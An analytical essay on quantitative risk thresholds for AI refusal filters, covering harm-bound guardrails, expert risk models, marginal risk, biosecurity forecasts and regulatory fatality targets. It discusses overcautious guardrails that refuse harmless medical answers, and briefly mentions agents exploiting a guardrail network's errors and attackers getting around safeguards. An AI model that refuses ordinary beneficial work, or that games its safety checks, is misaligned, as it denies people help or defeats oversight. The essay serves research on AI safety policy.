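The paper tests the rule in the earlier simulation of an agent whose actions may kill it. There are ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories about their rewards, and a reward above a certain level is fatal. With a small λ, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, even at the more lenient cutoffs, so few agents died but the agents earned little reward. With λ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories.

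The experiment offers little reason to prefer the cautious rule in practice, at least in this setting. For actions with a 50% chance of death, large values of λ usually gave estimates that were too low. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the guarantee is meaningful only if λ is below about one in 1,000, where the guardrail is likely to be most restrictive. The published results concern dangers such as 10% or 50% per action, so they don't test whether the rule can distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion.

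### Objections to the bound

The proof for changing conditions assumes that the true theory is among those the predictor considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note that the forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-written text, objects that this assumption makes the argument circular. To check it, a developer would have to establish that the predictor's picture of the world is adequate, and the guarantee was supposed to make that unnecessary.

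The objection is fair about the harm bound, and the paper states the assumption openly, but the note's claim that there is no fallback is too strong. According to the paper, the predictor will still settle on the theories closest to the truth if the data are independent. But a theory can be close to the truth in general and wrong about a rare poison, so this is little reassurance when the cutoff is a few in a billion.

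The paper also raises a problem with how harm is recorded. One theory might predict when an answer causes a death, and another when somebody records that it did. The two theories fit the data equally well as long as every death is recorded. If some deaths go unrecorded, the second theory fits the data better, and a predictor trained on that data would underestimate the danger. This could easily happen to an AI service, because fatal medical advice may rarely be discovered.

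Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the experiments as "toy settings" in which the calculations can be exact. For a real system, a neural network would have to approximate them, and Bengio asks how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit the network's errors. Bengio also lists overcaution as an open problem, because simple theories that fit the data, however much there is, may still treat harmless actions as harmful.

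### Caution with a tiny cutoff

Overcaution becomes much worse at the cutoffs that an annual target suggests. The next table gives a new calculation for an answer that has a 1% chance of causing a death under one theory and is harmless under every other. It assumes λ is just under 5 in 100 million.

| Weight of the theory that predicts harm | Estimate from averaging all theories | Estimate from the most cautious plausible theory |
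|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0, because the theory is too implausible to count |

A system that averages would release the answer in all three cases with a cutoff of one in 1,000, but would refuse in the first two with a cutoff of 8 in a billion. The cautious rule refuses in the first two cases at either cutoff. If the theory applied to every answer about healthcare, the system would refuse them all, even though it assigned the theory a 99.9999% probability of being wrong.

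More data would help in some cases. Suppose a predictor averages the harm probabilities from two theories, starting with equal weight on each. In the first theory, answers of a certain kind are harmless, and in the second, each has a 1% chance of causing a death. About 1,400 harmless outcomes would bring the average probability below 8 in a billion. If the second theory instead gives a chance of one in a million, it takes about 4.8 million. Large risks can therefore be ruled out quickly, but ruling out small ones takes millions of observed outcomes, as with the 3/n rule. No number of past outcomes can rule out a theory in which only a new kind of answer is dangerous.

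### Calibration at one in a million

A refusal filter could still work without a guarantee if its estimates were calibrated. To check this at one in a million, a developer would need about 10 million answers assigned that probability, which should lead to about ten deaths if the estimates are calibrated. At one in a billion, the check would take 10 billion answers. There seem to be few published tests of probabilities this small that language models themselves state, probably in part because such tests are expensive.

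Good calibration at ordinary probabilities is weak evidence of good calibration at very small ones. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), which isn't about language models, cites work showing that forecasts can pass standard calibration checks and still be unreliable for extreme events. Training on a measure that gives extreme events more weight doesn't guarantee reliable forecasts of them either.

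Ordinary training does little to penalise errors in tiny probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. If the true probability is one in a billion and the forecast is one in a million, the expected score worsens by about one trillionth. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that makes relative errors count about equally at every scale and lets the developer penalise underestimates more. However, it requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for deaths from AI answers.

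A more practical approach is to split the tiny probability into two larger ones and estimate each separately. The chance that a response causes a death through a certain kind of dangerous content is the chance that it contains such content, multiplied by the chance that such content leads to a death. If fewer than one in 625 responses with that content would lead to a death, the content stays within the allowed average as long as it occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, a rate that OpenAI's method can just about measure. None of these experiments measure the second probability, so a developer would have to rely mainly on expert judgement for it.

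## Expert estimates of the path from an answer to a death

Whether a dangerous answer leads to a death depends on what people do after reading it. Neither tests nor death records show how often such deaths occur, so estimates come mostly from experts. The usual method is to split the path from answer to death into steps and estimate a probability for each.

In misuse, the asker has to intend harm, the answer has to give them something they lacked, the attempt has to succeed, and people have to die as a result. In an accident, the asker only has to be in a position to get hurt. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of harm, as long as each is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

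### A wrong dose, step by step

Suppose a chatbot overstates the safe dose of a common medicine. The next table follows the answer to a possible death, with invented numbers.

| Step | Estimate | If every estimate is three times too low |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is about to take the medicine | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| They follow the answer, and would otherwise have taken a safe dose | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
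| The dose poisons them seriously | 1 in 20 | 3 in 20 |
| The poisoning kills them | 1 in 50 | 3 in 50 |
| Chance that the answer causes a death | 1 in a million | About 1 in 12,300 |

An error of a factor of three is small for estimates of this kind, but four such errors in the same direction multiply to a factor of 81. The central estimates give a probability of one in a million. If every estimate were three times too low, the true probability would be about one in 12,000, and if every estimate were three times too high, it would be one in 81 million. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, the system would release the answer based on the central estimates, but it should have refused if they were all three times too low.

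The errors in an expert's estimates of the steps partly cancel if they are independent. If four estimates are each typically off by a factor of three, their product is then typically off by a factor of nine. But an expert who thinks chatbots are dangerous may give high estimates at every step, and those errors will compound instead of cancelling.

Experts can also easily use the wrong probability for a step. Perhaps one in 50 patients with this kind of poisoning dies, but the rate might be one in 10 among people who follow a chatbot without checking, if they also tend to live alone and have nobody to call an ambulance. Using the general rate would then underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

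### A method for modelling AI risk

The most developed version of this approach comes from the research organisation SaferAI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small companies with ransomware, and multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. They break the probability of success into a probability for each step of the attack. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but splitting the attack too finely can leave out real routes to harm, and experts may picture different routes when they estimate different steps.

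The modellers first estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from historical data. They then ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss the results and estimate again.

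A computer simulation combines the experts' estimates by picking an expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. Drawing all the values in each round from one expert prevents an optimist's estimates from offsetting a pessimist's.

One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 human experts invited gave estimates for one scenario, and the language model gave estimates for every scenario. The study measured harm in dollars, so its results don't directly estimate deaths.

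In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected yearly harm. In the other two it reduced the expected harm, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers. But part of the apparent reduction came from the model's ranges, which were narrower than the baseline's and so cut off the high values and lowered the average.

Probability estimates from the human experts and the experts simulated by a language model differed by no more than 6% on average. On quantities such as the number of attackers, the model's estimates were up to 70% lower. When the simulation multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the model's. The agreement on probabilities is only mildly encouraging for a refusal cutoff, because these were fairly large probabilities of completing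 a step in an attack, not chances of one in a million.

### What the checks can establish

To test whether their expert reviewers were paying attention, SaferAI's researchers gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. The reviewer objected to all three. The researchers also gave the language model two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, and its estimates for the two differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

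These are sensible tests, but a reviewer can catch planted errors and still share the field's mistaken beliefs, and an estimator can give consistent answers that are wrong. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They would like to publish predictions before experiments on how much AI helps attackers, then compare the predictions with the results.

Some of the human estimates were also odd. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same number however capable the AI was. Some experts who were far from the group's view gave wide ranges, as one would hope, but others hardly widened theirs.

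The models also have structural limits. They don't account for more people attempting an attack as it becomes more likely to succeed, and they probably underestimate rare, very large losses. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at present. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

### From a yearly total to a single answer

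Such a model estimates the expected harm per year from one scenario, given everything attackers can do with AI. Assigning that harm to single answers requires more information, such as how many answers AI systems give on the subject. If the estimate is that AI adds 100 deaths a year through some kind of attack, and AI systems give a million answers a year on the subject, the average answer carries a risk of one in 10,000.

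But perhaps only 1,000 of the million answers go to people planning an attack. Each of those answers would then carry a risk of one in ten, and the other 999,000 almost none. A filter that could identify the dangerous askers would prevent all 100 deaths by refusing 1,000 answers. Without that ability, it would rate every answer at one in 10,000, which is below a cutoff of one in 1,000, and release them all.

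An attacker may also use hundreds of answers, so the operator needs a rule for dividing the harm among them without counting it twice. Some of those answers will come from other companies. SaferAI assumes in its models that attackers have full use of an AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around safeguards or by running a modified open-weight model. Part of the total harm would therefore come from answers that never pass through a given provider's filter.

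To set limits, Murray and colleagues suggest scaling an overall risk threshold down to one scenario, then calculating how effective the safeguards must be to keep that scenario's risk below the scaled threshold. Like the calculation for a safety valve, this gives a required level of protection rather than a refusal cutoff.

### Marginal risk

The second step in the chain, what the answer adds, depends on what the asker would do after a refusal. Risk analysts call this marginal risk, the difference between the risk with an AI system and the risk in some baseline situation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists baselines that AI developers might use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model.

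The choice can determine whether an answer passes. In the next table, which also uses invented numbers, someone who receives an answer has a 10-in-a-million chance of causing a death.

| What the asker would use instead | Chance of a death after a refusal | Harm probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 in a million |
| A search engine | 4 in a million | 6 in a million |
| A competitor's chatbot that answers the question | 9.9 in a million | 0.1 in a million |

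With a cutoff of one in a million, the system would withhold the answer in the first two cases and release the same answer in the third.

If the asker would go to the competitor, 0.1 in a million is the correct estimate of the risk a refusal would prevent. But if ten companies all reason this way, they could all release the answer and each report almost no added risk, even though together they had raised the risk by 6 in a million compared with a search engine. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model can look safe on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

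Williams, Dreksler and colleagues report that by October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also point out that the argument from competitors' risk fails for accidents such as bad health advice, which increase with the number of users. For example, a patient who gets a wrong dose from one chatbot might never have asked another.

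If the annual target covers AI as a whole, the yearly total has to be measured against a baseline without AI. Otherwise, companies can each leave out harm because another company's AI would have given the same answer, and nobody counts it. The asker's real alternatives, including other AIs, still matter when judging whether a particular refusal would save anyone. An operator therefore needs both baselines and should say which one each figure uses.

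Even with a fixed baseline, how much AI adds is hard to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed all three core tasks. These percentages represent about five and four people, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate.

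*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The baseline was again the internet alone. A modeller would put the added risk near zero using the first result, but might more than triple the chance of success using the second. AI has also become much more capable since mid-2025, so neither result is a safe guide to current systems.

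### An epidemic that hardly changes individual risk

The most detailed expert forecasts are for epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey in which 46 specialists estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

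An extra 1.2 percentage points, multiplied by 100,000 deaths, is 1,200 expected deaths a year. Spread over 8 billion people, that adds about 0.15 in a million to the average person's yearly risk. A fivefold increase in the chance of such an epidemic would thus use 15% of an annual target of one in a million. The 15% is a minimum, since the epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people. The added risk would reach the target if the average death toll were about 670,000.

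Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, finds a smaller increase in probability but reaches the opposite conclusion. Righetti estimates that certain future AI abilities, without new safeguards, would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti's central assumption is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, or 1.5 in a million per person, which is above the target. The median estimates of 11 reviewers imply an increase of 6,000 deaths a year, or 0.75 in a million per person, which is below the target.

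The true gap between these estimates and the target may be larger. Righetti's total of 14,000 deaths a year with AI's help appears to be a median, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. An annual target should be compared with the mean, which is higher than the median when a few very bad outcomes are possible. If the estimates were lognormally distributed, the mean would be about 58,000 deaths, four times the median, or about 7 in a million.

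Individual risk doesn't reflect how many people would die in a single event, so regulators also limit societal risk. HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people is one in 5,000 a year. The added risk of an epidemic in the 2025 survey is 60 times that limit, and the epidemic would kill at least 2,000 times as many people. HSE's limit applies to a single site, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the individual target does little to restrict disasters of this size.

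The blind spot doesn't extend to the very largest disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median forecast from four AI models of a 0.01% chance that, within 12 months, AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. That alone would give the average person a risk of death of at least 10 in a million, ten times the target.

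### How far forecasters disagree

Individual estimates vary widely around the median. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference between the quartiles. The four AI models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, while human experts gave 2%.

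The median of 0.3% is also puzzling because the earlier forecast rose to 1.5% on the condition that AI matched the virologists. OpenAI's o3 model had met that condition by April 2025, before Parry and colleagues ran their survey. Their definition was broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels were different, but the comparison suggests that when a capability arrives, experts may not raise their forecasts as much as they say they would.

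The same people had also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the true figure. After they learned the result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial showed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would roughly double their estimate. A simple chain of probabilities would multiply it by five, but their definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which don't depend on what novices can do.

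Some forecasts can't be used in the calculation because they combine deaths with other losses. In a survey of 272 researchers, respondents gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophic harm by 2030, according to InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026), a summary of an Axios report. MIT FutureTech, which helped run the survey, defines catastrophic harm to include either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. The 12% would mean a risk of about 3 in a million per person per year if every such catastrophe killed a million people, but it would have no bearing on an annual fatality target if the losses were all financial.

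### Whether to use the numbers

These disagreements are a good reason not to use expert estimates as a cutoff. A filter with a cutoff of one in a million would treat an answer at 0.9 in a million differently from one at 1.1 in a million, and nobody can estimate an answer's chance of leading to a death so precisely. A regulator may also mistake precise figures for measurements when they are several people's guesses.

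The main reply is that a company makes the same assumptions when it leaves the numbers out. If it answers a million questions a year on some subject and believes that this causes fewer than ten deaths, it is assuming a mean harm probability below one in 100,000 per answer. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* asks AI companies that consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to quantify that belief so that others can criticise it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* similarly urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

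This is a strong argument for publishing the estimates, but a weaker one for letting a filter act on them. An operator could publish them and still filter carefully by comparing the whole range with the cutoff. In the earlier example, the estimated risk from the wrong dose ranges from one in 81 million to one in 12,300. With a cutoff of one in 1,000, the operator could release that answer even if all four estimates were three times too low. A cutoff of one in 100,000 falls inside the range, so the operator would need better evidence about the weakest step or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the estimate, such as showing the dose from the official leaflet.

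## Which annual target applies to AI, and how much of it one provider may use

Even with a good estimate of an answer's risk, someone has to choose a limit to compare it with. The calculations so far have used a target of one in a million a year, Britain's boundary for "broadly acceptable" risk, and assumed that one provider's AI answers may use all of it. A regulator could reasonably change either choice, which could move the limit per answer by a factor of 50 or more.

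### Why so many regulators use the same number

Many regulators use a limit of one in a million a year for individual risk. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few have worked them out by systematically comparing costs and benefits. If regulators copied this limit too, its wide use is little better evidence that it would suit AI than the original choice was.

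Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly frequency ranges from one in a million (a British limit for transporting dangerous substances) to one in 100 billion (a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started from background risk instead. Under its safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and operating the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. Many people in the industry had argued for 1%. The goals were a policy statement, not a regulation, but they influenced later rules.

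Accidents kill roughly 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the two goals are about 0.5 and 2 in a million. These are close to the British figure, but for AI the method gives very different limits depending on which background risk a regulator chooses. For a regulator worried that chatbots contribute to suicides, the obvious comparison is the suicide rate of about 9 in 100,000, and 0.1% of that is 0.09 in a million. Using deaths from all causes, about one in 100 a year, gives a limit of 10 in a million, which is about 110 times higher. The 0.1% rule does not specify which background risk to use.

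### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. He compared the death rates of common activities with their economic benefits and concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

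In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) examined whether Starr's relationships were valid and whether his method could support them. The method assumes that people know the risks they run and have a real choice about them. But a driver may have no other way to get to work, and few people know the death rate for any activity. Inferring an acceptable risk from the popularity of chatbots would have the same problems, because users can't know how often the answers lead to deaths.

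The distinction between chosen and imposed risks is more widely accepted than Starr's factor of 1,000. *On Markets for Risk* observes that people tend to accept, and even seek, risks they would never impose on others. Geistfeld (2001) argues that when someone imposes a risk without consent, the potential victims' safety deserves more weight than the ordinary economic interests of the person imposing it. In an analysis of accident law, Geistfeld finds that victims receive too little compensation for some imposed risks of death. An AI provider therefore can't justify a risk to bystanders just by showing that its users would pay more for the answers than the deaths would cost in damages.

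British regulators allow a much smaller difference than Starr's. HSE's upper limit is ten times higher for workers than for the public, and its lower boundary is the same for both. The table shows how much the choice of ratio matters for harm to users, assuming the earlier figure of 1,000 answers a year.

| How much more risk a user may bear than a bystander | User's annual target | Limit on the mean chance that an answer kills its user |
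|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Ten times as much | 10 in a million | 10 in a billion |
| 1,000 times as much | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The last row would allow a million deaths a year among a billion users, which few people would call acceptable even if the users had freely chosen to ask.

The middle row is easier to defend because users benefit from the answers and can check them or stop asking. It would also make the limits for the two kinds of harm almost equal. If bystanders keep a target of one in a million, each answer may carry an average risk of 8 in a billion to them. Users are bystanders too, so this uses one in a million of their target of ten in a million. The remaining nine in a million allow each answer an average risk of 9 in a billion to the user.

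But someone can choose to ask a question without choosing its risk. A climber can see the drop, whereas someone who asks about a dose usually can't tell that the answer is wrong. Children and people in crisis may be unable to weigh the risk at all. The risk can also fall on someone who isn't a user, such as a patient whose doctor asks a chatbot about a treatment. The patient didn't choose to ask and may not know that anyone did. These people should not all get the looser target just because they appear in the provider's records or because someone asked on their behalf.

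### Dread and blame

People also fear some deaths more than others, so a regulator might want a stricter target for deaths from an AI-designed poison than for deaths on the road. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports HSE-funded research on this question.

One of their studies asked 78 people to choose between small increases in the risk of dying from two causes. Someone who is indifferent between an extra 10 in 50 million from one cause and an extra 30 in 50 million from another gives the first risk three times as much weight. Participants chose once knowing only the risk levels and again after learning the causes. The study measured dread as the difference between the two sets of answers.

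People clearly dreaded murder, train accidents, drowning and fires in public places, but had little or no dread of pedestrian accidents. They also gave less weight to causes that were unlikely to kill them, which roughly cancelled out the effect of dread for several of the dreaded causes. Chilton and colleagues therefore recommended one value for preventing a death from any of the causes they studied, £1.38 million in 2004 prices. This most directly affects a cutoff that puts a price on each death. Such a cutoff would have halved if dread had doubled that price.

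In a second study, researchers asked people to judge as citizens instead of thinking about their own safety, and this time blame affected the answers. People gave preventing rail passengers' deaths clear priority over preventing car drivers' deaths, but the questions had described the drivers as mainly to blame. When the researchers used the responses to predict the result for blameless drivers, preventing a rail passenger's death counted only 1.16 times as much as preventing a driver's.

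So the case for a stricter limit on harm to bystanders seems to rest more on consent and blame than on dread. A bystander killed in a poisoning that a chatbot helped to plan did nothing to cause it, whereas a user harmed after ignoring three warnings contributed to their own harm. However, a provider could easily abuse that argument by attaching warnings to everything.

### A tenth of the target, split five ways

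Even if one in a million is the right total, a single provider can't use all of it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of experts who met in Oxford to discuss standards for AI risk. It points out that discussions of AI risk often concern one company's procedures, while society accepts the combined risk from all companies.

Suppose a regulator gives AI answers a tenth of the annual target and divides that tenth equally among five providers. Each provider may then use a fiftieth of the target, so its budget falls from 8,000 expected deaths a year to 160. If it releases a trillion answers a year, the allowed average falls from 8 expected deaths per billion answers to 0.16.

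The fiftyfold cut assumes that each of the five providers releases a trillion answers, for a total of 5 trillion. If the five release a trillion between them, each has a fifth of the budget and a fifth of the answers, so the allowed average is 8 in ten billion. The limit is then tighter only because AI was given a tenth of the target.

That decision is also the more debatable of the two. HSE applies its boundary to a given hazard, and people live with many hazards, so a regulator could treat AI answers as one hazard and allow them the full one in a million. A tenth of that makes more sense if the target has to cover everything AI does, including driving cars and running power grids. US rules for rocket launches show how the limit depends on what it covers. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: debris, toxic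 gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. A developer who applied the 30 to a whole launch, or the 100 to each danger, would be wrong by a factor of about three.

Instead of splitting the providers' share equally, a regulator could divide it in proportion to the number of answers each provider gives, so that every provider has the same limit per answer. The next table compares the two methods as the market changes, starting from five providers with a trillion answers each.

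| Change in the market | Allowed average with equal shares, per ten billion answers | Allowed average with shares in proportion to answers, per ten billion answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| A sixth provider adds a trillion new answers | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| A sixth provider takes a sixth of every rival's traffic | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One provider's traffic doubles | 0.8 for that provider, 1.6 for the others | 1.3 for all |
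| Every provider's traffic doubles | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under either method, a new company that brings new traffic forces the others to refuse more, even if their own services haven't changed. With proportional shares, a rival's growth has the same effect, and a company can increase its allowance by padding its traffic with harmless answers. With equal shares, only the company that grows has to refuse more, but if one of the five companies split itself in two, its total allowance would rise by two thirds.

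Neither method accounts for what the answers are for. A service that mainly advises patients may need a larger share than one that mainly corrects spelling. Open-weight models also need a share, although nobody can enforce it on privately run copies. If the regulator reserves a fifth of the AI allowance for these models, the other providers share 640 deaths instead of 800.

Caputo and colleagues describe how a company might work within a risk budget. It would estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk and what it costs, then choose any combination that brings the total risk within the budget. They contrast this with a regulator that requires particular safeguards whatever the cost, which may be better while the science is immature or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to weigh risk against cost.

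### When refusing costs lives

All these budgets include the deaths that answers cause but leave out the deaths they prevent. Refusing to explain how to make a poison probably causes no deaths, but if a system refuses to tell someone that their symptoms suggest a heart attack, that person may stay at home and die.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which proposes thresholds in log-odds, assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option. It says that where withholding itself carries risk, the right threshold needs separate analysis. If the designers define the harmful event as "this person dies this year", which measures net risk, comparing release with refusal already accounts for any chance that the answer saves the person. Defining it as "an AI answer kills this person" measures gross risk and leaves that chance out.

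Suppose 100 million people a year ask a system for medical advice, and each answer has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing the person who asked and a 4-in-100,000 chance of saving them. (These numbers are invented.) The answers would cause 1,000 deaths a year and prevent 4,000. A cutoff of 8 in a billion on gross risk, which ignores the lives saved, would block all of these answers, so 3,000 more people would die each year. The same cutoff on net risk, which subtracts the chance of saving the user, would allow an answer with this benefit to carry a risk of death of just over 4 in 100,000, about 5,000 times the gross-risk limit.

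Refusing these answers saves lives only if fewer than one in 100,000 of the people refused would die because they didn't get an answer. To estimate that, an operator would need to know what people do after a refusal. Some will call a doctor, and the refusal may even help them, but others live hours from a hospital or can't afford care.

A dispute about air travel involved the same calculation. Chilton and colleagues describe a proposal to require children under two to fly in their own safety seats on American aircraft instead of on a parent's lap. The FAA at first resisted because the cost of an extra seat would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous. Newman and colleagues estimated that the rule would increase deaths overall if more than 5–10% of the families switched to driving. Even without counting road deaths, they estimated that it would cost $1.3 billion per death prevented,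 assuming $200 a seat. The FAA later endorsed the proposal anyway.

Part of the explanation is that the aviation regulator is held accountable for children who die in air crashes but not for those who die on the road. An AI provider is in a similar position. A family may find an answer that led to a death on a phone and sue, but if someone dies after a refusal, the log records only that the filter worked as intended.

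### Why regulators resist offsetting

There are better reasons not to simply subtract lives saved from lives lost. In the medical example, the same people run the risk and get the benefit. Offsetting one person's risk with another person's benefit is much harder to justify.

In the four-group example, the system without a filter causes 11,011 expected deaths a year, 10,000 of them from the million most dangerous answers. Suppose the 100 million answers in the one-in-100,000 group are the medical answers just described, which prevent 4,000 deaths. An operator who could subtract these would report 7,011 net deaths, within the budget of 8,000, and could switch the filter off. The operator would then be using the patients' survival to justify 10,000 deaths among other people, who would get nothing in return.

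Geistfeld's argument about consent applies here, as does HSE's idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. American regulators have generally refused similar trades. For example, a nuclear plant could not get permission to release more radiation by paying to reduce the radiation from outdated X-ray machines elsewhere.

Another objection is practical, since lives saved are at least as hard to count as lives lost and a provider has an incentive to overestimate them. Caputo and colleagues agree that a decision should account for the benefits people lose when a company withholds a system, but they consider those benefits so diffuse and hard to measure that standards should focus on harm for now. Koessler and colleagues would let larger benefits justify a higher limit, which keeps the benefits out of the yearly count. They describe how maritime regulators did this by using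 company revenue to measure benefit, calculating aviation's revenue per death, and applying the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since it may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

A sensible compromise would allow offsetting within a single answer when the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, but forbid it between people. The operator would use net risk when deciding whether to give medical advice to the person who needs it, and gross risk when assessing harm to bystanders. The operator would still need evidence about the lives saved, but a provider could not offset dangerous answers on other subjects with good medical advice.

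### What experts say about setting the limit

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how governments and companies should set such limits. They invited 379 people from policy networks and AI research in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average score |
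|---|---|
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different types of harm should have different limits | 1.22 |
| Limits from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Risk limits should draw on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk limits should draw on limits in other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Risk limits should draw on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risk limits should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
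| AI companies alone should set the limits | −1.43 |

The experts mildly favoured borrowing limits from other industries but were slightly more inclined to doubt that those limits apply to AI. The case for using one in a million is similarly mixed. The experts were indifferent to using everyday risks as a benchmark, which suggests that Starr's method has few supporters left. Caputo and colleagues do mention it as a possible starting point, along with surveys of the people affected.

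The experts also supported the other parts of the British system: a lower limit for broadly acceptable risk and an ALARP duty between the two limits. They preferred that panels of governments, companies, academics and affected people set the limits.

In a public consultation alongside the survey, 45 participants answered open questions online. Thirteen discussed limits on the probability and severity of harm, and some doubted that such limits were practical. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Such a small, self-selected group can't represent public opinion. Neither the survey nor the consultation asked how large a yearly risk of death from AI people would accept, which is what a regulator would most need to know before replacing one in a million with another number.

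### The units in AI companies' rules

AI companies have published little that a regulator could compare with an annual target. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They think a company should state the maximum risk it will accept, giving both the probability and the severity of harm. All 12 scored below 25% on defining this limit, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover written commitments, so a company could have more precise limits in private. But Stelling and colleagues note that without a stated limit, outsiders can't easily tell if a company later relaxes its standards.

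Some rules for single requests contain numbers. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes a "failure budget" for each use of a language model. Per 1,000 requests, the budget is one failure for critical uses, such as credit decisions and medical triage, five for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as three failures and a minor one as half a failure.

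This budget allows a medical service one critical failure per 3,000 requests. At that rate, the service would stay within an allowed average of 8 expected deaths per billion answers only if fewer than one in about 42,000 of those failures killed someone. Spelling mistakes in a patient's record might kill that rarely, but missed heart attacks kill far more often.

Units are easy to get wrong, even with a formula. In Bajaj's worked example, a credit service has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests, which together count as five. Bajaj reports that this uses 50% of the budget and gives the service a warning, but by the paper's own formula it uses 5%, and the service is healthy.

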